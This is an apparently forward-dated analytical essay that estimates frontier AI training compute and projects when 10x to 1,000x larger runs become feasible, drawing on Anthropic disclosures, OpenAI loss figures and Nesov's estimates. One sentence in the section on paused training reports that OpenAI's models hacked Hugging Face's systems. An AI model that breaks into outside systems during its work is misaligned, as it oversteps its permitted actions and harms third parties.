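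The statement also covers only released models. Kaplan's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and Anthropic could have trained any of them with more compute. Nesov thinks Anthropic may have distilled Opus 4.8 partly from Mythos 5, a larger model. The compute used to train Mythos 5 would not normally count towards Opus 4.8's total.

Nesov had estimated the size of the Opus 4 models by asking how large they could be if Anthropic earned a plausible profit at the prices it charged. After the disclosure, he assumed that the chips serving users run less efficiently than he had thought. A model of a given size then costs more to serve, so the same price and profit imply a smaller model. He also reduced his estimate of the training text per parameter. The totals in this table are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

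| Estimate for the Opus 4 models | Before the disclosure | After the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 3e26 FLOP | 7e25 FLOP |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| H100s needed | about 50,000 | about 25,000 |

The compute falls by a factor of four, but the number of chips only halves because 16-bit arithmetic is slower. Either way, the run would take about 12 weeks at 40% utilisation. The new figures are no better measured than the old ones, because Nesov adjusted several uncertain assumptions until the result fell below the limit Anthropic had announced. Other combinations of assumptions would fit equally well.

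### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026. On AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the company's best models had improved by about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the trend.

A larger base model would explain this well. Better methods alone would probably have helped Opus 4.7 too, unless its pretraining was already finished. Nesov previously estimated about 1e27 FLOP for the best models of 2026, but he now uses an estimate of 3e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic for Fable 5.0. That is less than the 4.6e26 FLOP estimated for Grok 3, which came out more than a year earlier. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 have the same pretraining loss, 0.250, so they may well share a base model, in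 which case the 3e26 estimate would apply to both.

Models also improved in ways other than size. Opus 5.5, released in September, has a loss of 0.243 and scores 177.4 on AECI, compared with 169.9 for Fable 5. Nesov attributes Opus 5.5's low loss to new pretraining methods that reduce the compute needed by about a factor of three. By that estimate, a developer could now reproduce Fable 5.0 with about 1e26 FLOP.

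This progress seems to have continued in the three internal models, whose losses fall from 0.238 in August to 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. The November model scores 186.3 on AECI, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the best released model. That lead equals about six months of progress at the earlier rate. Nesov thinks even this model may be about the same scale as Fable, with its lead coming from better methods.

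### What OpenAI's loss figures show about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had published its own pretraining losses on 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss, and pass each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The post doesn't give the training compute for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 flagship, but the losses show how its pretraining compares with that of earlier models. AECI scores from Kaplan's charts, as reported by 凤凰网, show how capable the finished models were.

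| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The first three rows are the clearest evidence yet of how much OpenAI gained without better pretraining. From GPT-4o to o3, loss hardly changed while capability rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o3 but was less capable. The nearly identical losses of GPT-4o and o3 also fit Kourabi and Patel's claim that o1 and o3 came from the same base model as GPT-4o, although a similar base model, such as GPT-4.1, might have had about the same loss.

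OpenAI's later progress included a large improvement in pretraining. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better almost three years later. Loss fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, and an unreleased model from November has reached 0.732.

Loss fell by 13% from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, but the increase in compute this implies depends almost entirely on the scaling law used. With the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 paper, it corresponds to about 17 times more effective compute. But GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's compute and only about 4% lower loss. If each tenfold increase reduces loss by just 4%, the step to GPT-6.2 Astra took about 5,000 times more effective compute. Neither figure separates the effect of additional chips from that of better methods.

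The test adds further uncertainty. OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, so adding code to the training data would lower the loss without improving predictions of other kinds of text as much. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes that the figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the newer models look worse than they are. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

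According to 凤凰网, the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's loss has been falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026, without a similar acceleration in capability scores. OpenAI attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems doing the research. Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5 is therefore probably correct, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much more.

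### Where the rest of Anthropic's compute went

Anthropic's final training runs used only a small part of its chips. With a million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, a run of 1e26 FLOP takes about three days. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, this run costs about $140 million.

Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use of Claude in the first half of 2026, about two thirds of its compute bill, according to Tom's Hardware. Ten training runs of 1e26 FLOP each would have cost less than a quarter of that. The runs' share could be higher because reasoning training uses chips less fully than pretraining, but most of the money must have gone to other work. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the compute bill, down from 44% a year earlier.

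According to 凤凰网, Kaplan explains that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need large amounts of compute, while the FLOP of a single run have become a poor guide to capability. Anthropic's internal use of Claude is growing especially fast. Valued at customer prices, it rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Staff use Claude for work including running experiments, preparing training data and writing code.

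This spending seems to have made research faster. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3x to 3x. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thinks AI systems working on AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. The evidence for the acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models. With released models alone, one can still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

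Outsiders can't check the report properly because Anthropic removed key passages before publication. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

If METR is right, chips used for research can do more for the next model than the same chips added to its training run. Kaplan thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 1e26 FLOP in a single run. This is a much stronger claim than the one about 2026, and it assumes that better methods will keep replacing scale. But Anthropic itself plans a new frontier pretraining run, which Nesov expects to be far larger.

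### Does training compute still grow fivefold a year?

If training compute had grown fivefold a year since Grok 3, the largest run would have reached about 8e27 FLOP by December 2026. Most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than an eightieth of that, or less than about 1e26 FLOP. An increase from GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP to 1e26 FLOP in 2026 is growth of less than 1.7x a year.

This doesn't refute the fivefold trend, which describes the largest runs by any developer, because OpenAI, Google or xAI may have trained something much larger. But Epoch AI acknowledges that it has had limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025, so the claim that growth has continued at that rate through 2026 is mostly an extrapolation. A developer's total compute is not a reliable guide to the size of its training runs. OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of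 2025, and in the same period it replaced GPT-4.5 with a model that probably took less training compute.

The disclosure also gives reason to doubt outside estimates in general. Analysts usually infer the size of a company's models from its chips, spending or prices, and assume that a company with more compute will put much of it into the final run. Nesov's fourfold revision for the Opus 4 models suggests how far off such estimates can be. There is still no official figure to correct the estimates for Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra.

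California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 1e26 FLOP as the threshold for treating a model as a frontier model, and Anthropic has called for a threshold of 1e25 FLOP since June 2026. BackslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large clusters would miss dangerous projects, because a capable model might need far fewer chips than the agreements' designers expected. Nesov replied that this depends on which abilities are dangerous. He estimates that matching Fable 5.0 would take about 1e26 FLOP even with the new methods, and that matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

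### Paused and postponed training

OpenAI wrote in early September that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face (reported by Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

Anthropic postponed its next large pretraining run. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the start had moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the trained parameters, from theft. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

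Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and similar work, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continue and that Anthropic may extend the delay.

Outsiders can't verify the original schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that only Anthropic's own documents mention either date. But Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already reported a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Even *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that the company postponed something.

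Six weeks make little difference to forecasts measured in years, because compute growing fivefold a year rises about 20% in that time. Moving 100 researchers could matter more if it slows the search for better methods.

Amodei's other proposals could have a larger effect. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors, and he suggested that a law should initially require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's internal models of August, September and November came one to two months apart. At that pace, a 90-day wait would always keep researchers at least one generation behind the newest model, but it would not limit the size of any training run.

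Nesov guesses the postponed run will take about 1.5e27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. He had expected a 2027 frontier model to take 6e27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. His new figure is five times his estimate for Fable 5.0 but only about three times his estimate for Grok 3, which will be almost two years old when the run starts.

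## When the next 10x, 100x and 1,000x become feasible

Most Claude models of 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. Colossus 2 could perform 1e26 FLOP in about two days at 40% utilisation, so the hardware for far larger runs already exists. A run is feasible once the chips are in place and one developer could assign them to it, whether or not anyone does. Few people have published dated forecasts for the next 10x, 100x and 1,000x, so most of the dates in this section are simple calculations from growth rates and chip counts.

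### Three starting points

| Starting point | Training compute | 10x | 100x | 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2e25 FLOP | 2e26 | 2e27 | 2e28 |
| Typical Claude model of 2026 | under 1e26 FLOP | 1e27 | 1e28 | 1e29 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 5e26 FLOP | 5e27 | 5e28 | 5e29 |

Grok 4 is the largest run with a published estimate, at 5e26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The true figure may be somewhat lower. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million, at about $2.05 per H100-hour, which implies 240 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that many hours supply only 3.4e26 FLOP. Reaching 5e26 would take 58% utilisation or some 8-bit arithmetic.

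The Claude figure is an upper limit, and typical models may be well below it. Anthropic told the AI writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though future models would be much bigger (quoted by the blogger Willison, 2025). Epoch AI estimates 3.4e25 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, but labels the Opus 4 estimate "Speculative".

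The choice of starting point matters about as much as the growth rate. Starting from ten times as much compute delays every multiple by the time compute takes to grow tenfold, which is 1.4 years at 5x growth a year, 1.8 years at 3.55x and 2.5 years at 2.5x. Grok 4 took 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, so a thousandfold increase over Grok 4 comes 2 years later than one over GPT-4 at 5x growth a year, and 3.5 years later at 2.5x.

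### What one site can train

A 100-day run on all 1.5 million H100-equivalents of Colossus 2, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, would come to

1.5e6 chips × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64e6 seconds = 5.2e27 FLOP

That is 260 times GPT-4, at least 52 times a typical 2026 Claude model and 10 times Grok 4. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The same run there would reach 1.3e28 FLOP, which is 640 times GPT-4, 130 times the Claude model and 26 times Grok 4. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Over 100 days, that would be about 1.5e28 FLOP, slightly more than the Hyperion run.

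These results depend on how the developer uses the site. Each row of the table after the first changes one assumption.

| Use of the site | Colossus 2 | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site, 100 days, 16-bit | 5.2e27 FLOP | 1.3e28 FLOP |
| 8.6 months instead of 100 days | 1.4e28 FLOP | 3.3e28 FLOP |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit | 1.0e28 FLOP | 2.6e28 FLOP |
| A quarter of the site | 1.3e27 FLOP | 3.2e27 FLOP |
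| Half the time on reasoning training at 10% utilisation | 3.2e27 FLOP | 8.0e27 FLOP |

A developer that used a quarter of Colossus 2 for a 100-day run in 16-bit arithmetic would get 1.3e27 FLOP. Using all of it for 8.6 months in 8-bit arithmetic would give 2.7e28, about 20 times as much. At 5x growth per year, training compute takes almost two years to increase that much.

The 40% is somewhat high. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pretraining on H800s and 5–20% for reinforcement learning.

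They estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. Giving a whole site to one run can be consistent with such small shares. If a developer had four sites of equal size, using one of them for a single 100-day run would take only 7% of the developer's total chip time for the year. That is harder for xAI, which has only one site as large as Colossus 2 and rents part of it to Anthropic.

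A developer can also train one model across several sites. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said that some locations could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, argues that developers could instead build smaller data centres near power plants with a few hundred megawatts to spare, and link them for training. So although the largest single site is a convenient benchmark, a training run could use more power than that site can supply.

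Hardware is clearly sufficient for a training run of 1e27 FLOP, which would take Colossus 2 about 19 days. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed that much compute to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. Since September 2025, forecasters have been working on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which concerns a run of that size before June 2027. They have to judge whether a developer will want to do it.

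### Dates for raw compute

The next table projects training compute from Grok 4's release in July 2025 at three annual growth rates. The 5x rate is the trend in the largest language models, 3.55x is the growth rate *Slowdown After 2028* gives for training systems, and 2.5x is the growth in newly sold computing power. The last two rows assume that budgets stop rising at the end of 2029, after which training compute grows only 1.4x a year as computing gets cheaper.

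| Growth per year | 10x Grok 4 | 100x Grok 4 | 1,000x Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | December 2026 | spring 2028 | late 2029 |
| 3.55x | spring 2027 | early 2029 | end of 2030 |
| 2.5x | start of 2028 | mid-2030 | early 2033 |
| 3.55x to the end of 2029, then 1.4x | spring 2027 | early 2029 | late summer 2033 |
| 2.5x to the end of 2029, then 1.4x | start of 2028 | mid-2031 | spring 2038 |

An error in the compute estimate for Grok 4 wouldn't change these dates, because the starting point and the target would change by the same factor. The error would, however, change which sites can reach the target. Starting from Grok 3, which took nearly as much compute but came out five months earlier, would make every date about five months earlier.

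If training compute grows 5x a year, the thousandfold increase comes in late 2029, just before a 2030 slowdown could delay it. A slowdown one year earlier would push the date to late 2032. Forecasts of a thousandfold increase "by 2030" therefore leave very little room for delay.

Judging by the largest sites, the 3.55x row seems the best guide. The trend dates models by their release, so 5x growth a year would require a model with ten times Grok 4's compute to be out already. A 100-day run that started on Colossus 2 in December 2026 would finish in March 2027, close to the 3.55x row's date for 10x. A run on Hyperion could finish in April 2028 with 26 times Grok 4's compute, or growth of 3.3x a year. Growth of 5x a year would require 85 times Grok 4's compute by then. A 200-day run in 8-bit arithmetic would supply enough FLOP, but it would not finish until that summer.

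The date when the next thousandfold increase becomes feasible depends on the baseline. On the 3.55x path, 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute becomes feasible in mid-2028, 1,000 times the Claude ceiling in autumn 2029, and 1,000 times Grok 4's training compute at the end of 2030.

Projected spending is a separate check on the later dates. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has a median scenario in which training compute grows 4.6x a year until 2030, when the largest cluster costs $200 billion. In the conservative scenario, that cost reaches only $30 billion because AI progress disappoints investors after the clusters now under construction are finished. In the aggressive scenario, it reaches about $1 trillion because investors expect widespread automation and developers get around permitting delays.

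If Nesov's price of $22,000 per 1e15 FLOP/s for a Blackwell system falls by a factor of 1.4 each year from 2026, it will be about $5,700 in 2030. The three clusters would then have 5, 35 and 175 million H100-equivalents. 100-day runs on them in 16-bit arithmetic would use 36, 240 and 1,200 times Grok 4's training compute.

Training with a thousand times Grok 4's compute by 2030 would take either a trillion dollars of hardware or a $200 billion cluster that runs for 200 days in 8-bit arithmetic. The second option is more believable, but it would still cost seven to nine times what *Slowdown After 2028* estimated for OpenAI's Abilene site.

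### Dates for effective compute

Better methods bring the dates forward, but nobody can measure well by how much. The next table adds a yearly gain from better methods of either 2x, close to what Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed from individual improvements, or 6x, the central estimate on the Rosetta Stone scale. Higher estimates mostly describe how fast followers catch up to the frontier.

| Growth in raw compute | Gain from methods | 10x Grok 4 | 100x Grok 4 | 1,000x Grok 4 |
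|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 2x | July 2026 | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 5x | 6x | March 2026 | November 2026 | July 2027 |
| 3.55x | 2x | September 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 |
| 3.55x | 6x | April 2026 | January 2027 | October 2027 |
| 2.5x | 2x | December 2026 | May 2028 | late 2029 |
| 2.5x | 6x | May 2026 | March 2027 | January 2028 |

With a 6x gain from algorithmic progress, the date when a thousandfold increase becomes feasible varies by about six months across the three growth rates for raw compute, compared with 15 months for a 2x gain. Forecasters who expect fast algorithmic progress therefore have less reason to care about data centres. But the calculation assumes that methods keep improving at the same pace when compute grows more slowly, and Gundlach and colleagues found reasons to doubt that.

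The table also assumes that a developer actually trains the larger models. Suppose a developer instead kept to runs of 1e26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4. In the 17 months from July 2025 to December 2026, methods would become 2.7 times more efficient at the low rate and 12.7 times at the high rate. A run of that size would then be equivalent to 0.5 or 2.5 times Grok 4, well short of the 10x that every row of the table shows by the end of 2026.

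### Nesov's projection from the chip roadmap

In 2026 Nesov estimated how large models could be each year, given the chips available to train them and serve them to users. He assumed three months of pretraining at 40% utilisation, in 8-bit arithmetic from 2024 on. Each year is a model's release year, and the model trains mostly on hardware installed by the end of the previous year.

| Year | Hardware for pretraining | Pretraining compute | Best total size (parameters) | Largest size that is practical to serve | Passes over the data |
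|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,000–25,000 A100s | 2.1e25 FLOP | about 1.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 1 |
| 2024 | 32,000 H100s | 2e26 FLOP | 4.2 trillion | 1.1–1.3 trillion | 1 |
| 2025 | 100,000 H100s | 6e26 FLOP | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion | 1 |
| 2026 | 200,000 H100s | 1.3e27 FLOP | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion | 1 |
| 2027 | 1 GW of Blackwell chips | 6e27 FLOP | 30 trillion | 83 trillion | 1.3 |
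| 2028 | 3 GW of Blackwell chips | 2e28 FLOP | 240 trillion | 442 trillion | 2.1 |
| 2029 | 5 GW of Rubin chips | 8e28 FLOP | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion | 2.9 |
| 2030 | 7 GW of Rubin chips | 1e29 FLOP | 790 trillion | 2,900 trillion | 3.1 |
| 2031 | 11 GW of Feynman chips | 2.2e29 FLOP | 1,400 trillion | at least 2,900 trillion | 3.9 |

Rubin is the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, Rubin Ultra is a version with more memory, and Feynman comes after both.

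The limit on serving comes from memory. To write one token for each of many users, the chips have to read nearly all of a model's parameters. They can do this quickly only inside a group of chips with very fast links, such as one Nvidia rack. A larger model has to pass each token through several racks in turn. Nesov assumed that parameters fill half of each rack's memory and that the other half holds the stored context of users' conversations. If reading a rack's whole memory takes T milliseconds, one pass through N racks takes

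(N + 1) × T / 2

He wanted 80 tokens per second and assumed a model can produce three tokens per pass, since developers have ways to guess several tokens ahead and check them together. That allows 37.5 milliseconds per pass. The first Blackwell racks take 24 milliseconds to read their memory, so two racks fit within the limit. Each has 14 terabytes, half of which holds about 14 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, so two racks give the 27 trillion in the table after rounding. Rubin's memory takes only 13 milliseconds to read, so four racks fit. Rubin Ultra then raises the memory per rack from about 20 to 110 terabytes, which explains the jump to 442 trillion parameters in 2028.

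From 2028, there is room for models in which only one parameter in 30 is active, instead of one in eight. Pretraining compute then becomes the main limit on model size, followed by text. Nesov uses a ratio of 240 tokens per active parameter for such models. At that ratio, the 2028 run would ideally have 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion tokens. He assumes that only 200 trillion different tokens exist, perhaps half of them text, which is too few by a factor of 4.5. He divides the shortfall equally between repetition and size, so the developer trains on the data √4.5 ≈ 2.1 times and makes the model 2.1 times larger than the ideal. By 2031, the shortfall is 15-fold and the model is about four times larger than it would be with unlimited data.

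Pretraining compute in this projection grows 15-fold between the 2026 and 2028 models, then 11-fold in the three years to 2031. Nesov guesses that effective pretraining compute rises about 20-fold by 2028, after adding a factor of two for the larger share of inactive parameters and subtracting some for the data shortage. The step to 2031 has no further gain from inactive parameters, and the data shortage is worse.

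By these figures, models pass 10 times Grok 4's compute in 2027, 100 times in 2029 and 440 times in 2031. At the same pace, they would pass 1,000 times in about 2032, which is later than the 1,000x date in the 3.55x row above, even though Nesov counts 8-bit operations. His 2028 figure looks realistic, because Hyperion alone could perform 2.6e28 FLOP in 100 days of 8-bit arithmetic.

Nesov has lowered his estimates since Anthropic's disclosure, which would push these dates back. He estimates that Fable 5.0 took 3e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The same chips could have done 6e26 FLOP in 8-bit, about half of what he had assumed for the largest models of 2026. His new guess for Anthropic's postponed run, 1.5e27 FLOP in 16-bit, also implies half the chip capacity of his earlier 2027 figure. If every later row is too high by the same factor, the hundredfold increase comes about six months later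 and the thousandfold increase almost a year later, in 2033.

### Objections to the projection

Readers questioned several of the inputs. One cited an interview in which the chip analyst Dylan Patel expected Anthropic to reach 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, while Nesov assumed 3 to 4 GW. Nesov replied that the higher number includes capacity that cloud companies use to sell access to Claude, which Anthropic can't use for training. This distinction is reasonable, but he interpolated his own figure from several loose clues.

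Another reader thought that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute. He or she cited Farseer, a newer scaling law with nine fitted constants instead of five, whose experiments show a pattern in the older formula's errors. If the reader is right, text will run short sooner than Nesov expects. Nesov answered that those experiments stop at 3e21 FLOP and that he prefers to assume a stable ratio. There is little evidence for either position at 2e28 FLOP, almost seven million times more compute.

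The most concrete objection is that the Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra is late and won't ship with the chip, according to a reader citing the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. The 2028 model depends on that rack because ordinary Rubin racks can serve only 83 trillion parameters at the intended speed. But the developer could still use the same 2e28 FLOP to train a smaller model. With one parameter in eight active and 120 tokens per active parameter, Nesov's method gives a model of about 75 trillion parameters, which ordinary racks could serve. By his estimates, the developer would lose up to half of the effective compute, or about five months of progress if raw compute grows fivefold a year.

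A delay at Nvidia would also affect companies unequally. Google's Ironwood TPUs come in pods of 256 chips with 49 terabytes of memory, two to three times as much as a Blackwell rack. Anthropic trains and serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to its co-founder Tom Brown in a video for investors transcribed by Willison (2026). OpenAI has depended more on Nvidia. In an earlier post, Nesov expected Nvidia's systems to remain behind until 2028 or 2029 for models with tens of trillions of parameters, but he later calculated that Blackwell racks could serve models with 20 to 27 trillion.

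### From a feasible run to a widely used model

A run can become feasible a year or more before many people use the resulting model. If Hyperion is complete in January 2028 and a run starts at once, pretraining would end in April. Three months of reasoning training would then last until July, and testing and release could easily take until the end of the year. A run on Colossus 2 that began in December 2026 and followed the same steps would produce a model in the second half of 2027. Any trial runs or failures would add more time.

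The hardware to serve a model at a good speed may arrive later than the hardware to train it. In 2024 a developer with 32,000 H100s could have trained a model of 4.2 trillion parameters, but by Nesov's calculation the servers of the time could run only about 1.3 trillion at a good speed. GPT-4.5 probably had the same problem. The large Blackwell racks weren't ready when it came out, so if it was as large as its compute suggests, OpenAI would have had to spread it over five Blackwell servers, with an upper limit of 44 tokens per second.

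Popular models need serving capacity on the scale of a gigawatt, and developers have to order it before they know how good the model will be. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which the company links to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Its customers already want more compute than it has, so serving a larger model leaves fewer chips for cheaper models that already sell.

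Price is probably a smaller obstacle than the sizes in the table suggest, because the cost of reading a token depends on active parameters. The 2028 model has six times as many active parameters as the 2026 one, but Nesov estimates that Rubin chips will make each operation 1.8 times cheaper, so the cost rises only 3.3-fold. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5, and the same increase would bring that to about $33. Some customers would pay that for difficult work, but few would for routine tasks.

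Outsiders will also learn of such runs late. Epoch AI's database includes only models that developers have made public, so its trend always lags behind the training. A developer can use an unreleased model for its own research or distil it into a smaller one, so users may benefit from a very large run before they can use the model it produced.

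## What the dates imply for when reasoning gains broaden

On the middle growth path in the previous section, training runs reach 10 times Grok 4's compute in 2027, 100 times in early 2029 and 1,000 times at the end of 2030. Broader reasoning gains would be large improvements in work that developers didn't specifically train a model to do. Predicting when they will come from these compute dates takes three premises:

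1. Broader gains require a stronger base model, reasoning training on the scale of pretraining, or both.
2. Developers will train such models roughly when the chips allow it.
3. Every tenfold increase in compute has a similar chance of bringing the broader gains.

If all three hold, the gains are most likely to come before about 2030, because compute grows fastest until then.

There is good evidence that the chips will exist, since one site can already support a training run with 10 times Grok 4's compute. It is less certain that developers will use them for runs that large, because most new Claude models over the past year took less than 1e26 FLOP. The evidence that a stronger base model is needed is mixed. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, larger models learned more from the same reasoning training, but their coding and science scores improved no more than those of smaller models. Grok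 4 may already have used about as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining, yet it was not clearly better than its smaller rivals. The equal chance assigned to each tenfold increase in compute is an assumption, because nobody has found a level of compute at which transfer begins.

### How much ability a tenfold increase buys

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that, for AI systems that already match the best human professionals, each tenfold increase in effective compute lets a developer simultaneously run three times as many copies, make each copy 1.25 times faster and raise its ability by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession. A gain in ability of that size would take a person from the middle of a profession to the 88th percentile.

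Greenblatt's main method converts models' percentiles on human exams into standard deviations, assuming that human ability follows a bell curve. GPT-4 beat its predecessor GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT (a college entrance exam), 1.2 on the LSAT (a law school entrance exam) and 1.9 on a calculus exam. The table shows this comparison and his others.

| Comparison | What grew | Gain per tenfold increase |
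|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, on exams | Effective compute, 10x to 30x | about 1 standard deviation |
| o1-preview to o1 to o3, on competition mathematics and programming | Reasoning training, about 10x per step | about 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, on Go | Training time within one run | 2 to 4 |
| Human brains, on IQ | Brain size | 2 to 6 |

The brain comparison starts from the finding that people with 12% larger brains have an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. A tenfold increase equals about 20 successive 12% increases, which would add 6 standard deviations. Greenblatt gives this little weight, though it raises his estimate somewhat.

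A reader objected that only reasoning training grew tenfold between the o-series models. Their total compute grew much less, the reader argued, so a tenfold increase in the total should bring a larger gain. Greenblatt thought the difference was small, because competitive programming depends mostly on reasoning training.

The comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is the most useful for predicting broader gains, because GPT-4 improved on law and language exams before reasoning training existed, whereas the o-series tests measure the skills that models practise in reasoning training. But exams are a poor substitute for professional work. Greenblatt also describes his error bars as huge and warns that returns could diminish beyond the human range.

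If raw compute grows 3.55x a year and methods improve 2x a year, his figure implies a gain of about one standard deviation a year. If budgets stop growing and raw compute grows only 1.4x a year, the gain falls to about 0.5 standard deviations a year, or about 0.2 if progress in methods slows along with compute growth, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

Nesov doubts that effective compute compounds over many years in this way. He argues that many new methods help only with the models and tests of their time, so their gains can't simply be multiplied together. He cites a direct comparison in which six years of refinements to the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of five, or 1.3x a year. A critic replied that the main advances, including the transformer itself, still help at larger scales. If Nesov is right, this weakens forecasts for 2031 much more than forecasts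 for 2027.

Task length is another possible measure of ability. A 2025 forum post compared models' training compute with the length of task they complete half the time, and found that models trained with ten times the compute completed tasks about five times as long. For four GPT models alone, the factor was 3.2. The fit overstates the effect of compute, because the gains came partly from better methods. The post's author later said he no longer considered the data relevant, because task lengths had grown faster since reasoning models appeared and outsiders lacked accurate compute figures for the newer closed models.

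The Claude models of 2026 confirm his doubts. Most used no more than five times GPT-4's compute, so the fit predicts that they can complete tasks about three times as long as GPT-4 could. But time horizons doubled every seven months up to 2025, and that trend alone would make them about 85 times longer between GPT-4's release and December 2026.

Time horizons are also a narrow measure. According to METR (2026), task lengths are based on how long the tasks took professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Longer horizons are therefore weak evidence of progress in law or medicine. METR also warns that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more.

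### How a compute slowdown would affect time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues separate the effects of compute and methods. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the algorithmic multiplier. Methods improve through experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. After an adjustment period of some months, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, then

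growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of horizons.

The researchers estimate γ at 0.454 from the Llama and Qwen families, so with methods fixed, ten times more training compute lets models complete tasks 2.8 times as long. That is less than either factor in the forum post. But OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so a tenfold increase in research compute went with tasks roughly ten times as long. In the researchers' model, better methods account for more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

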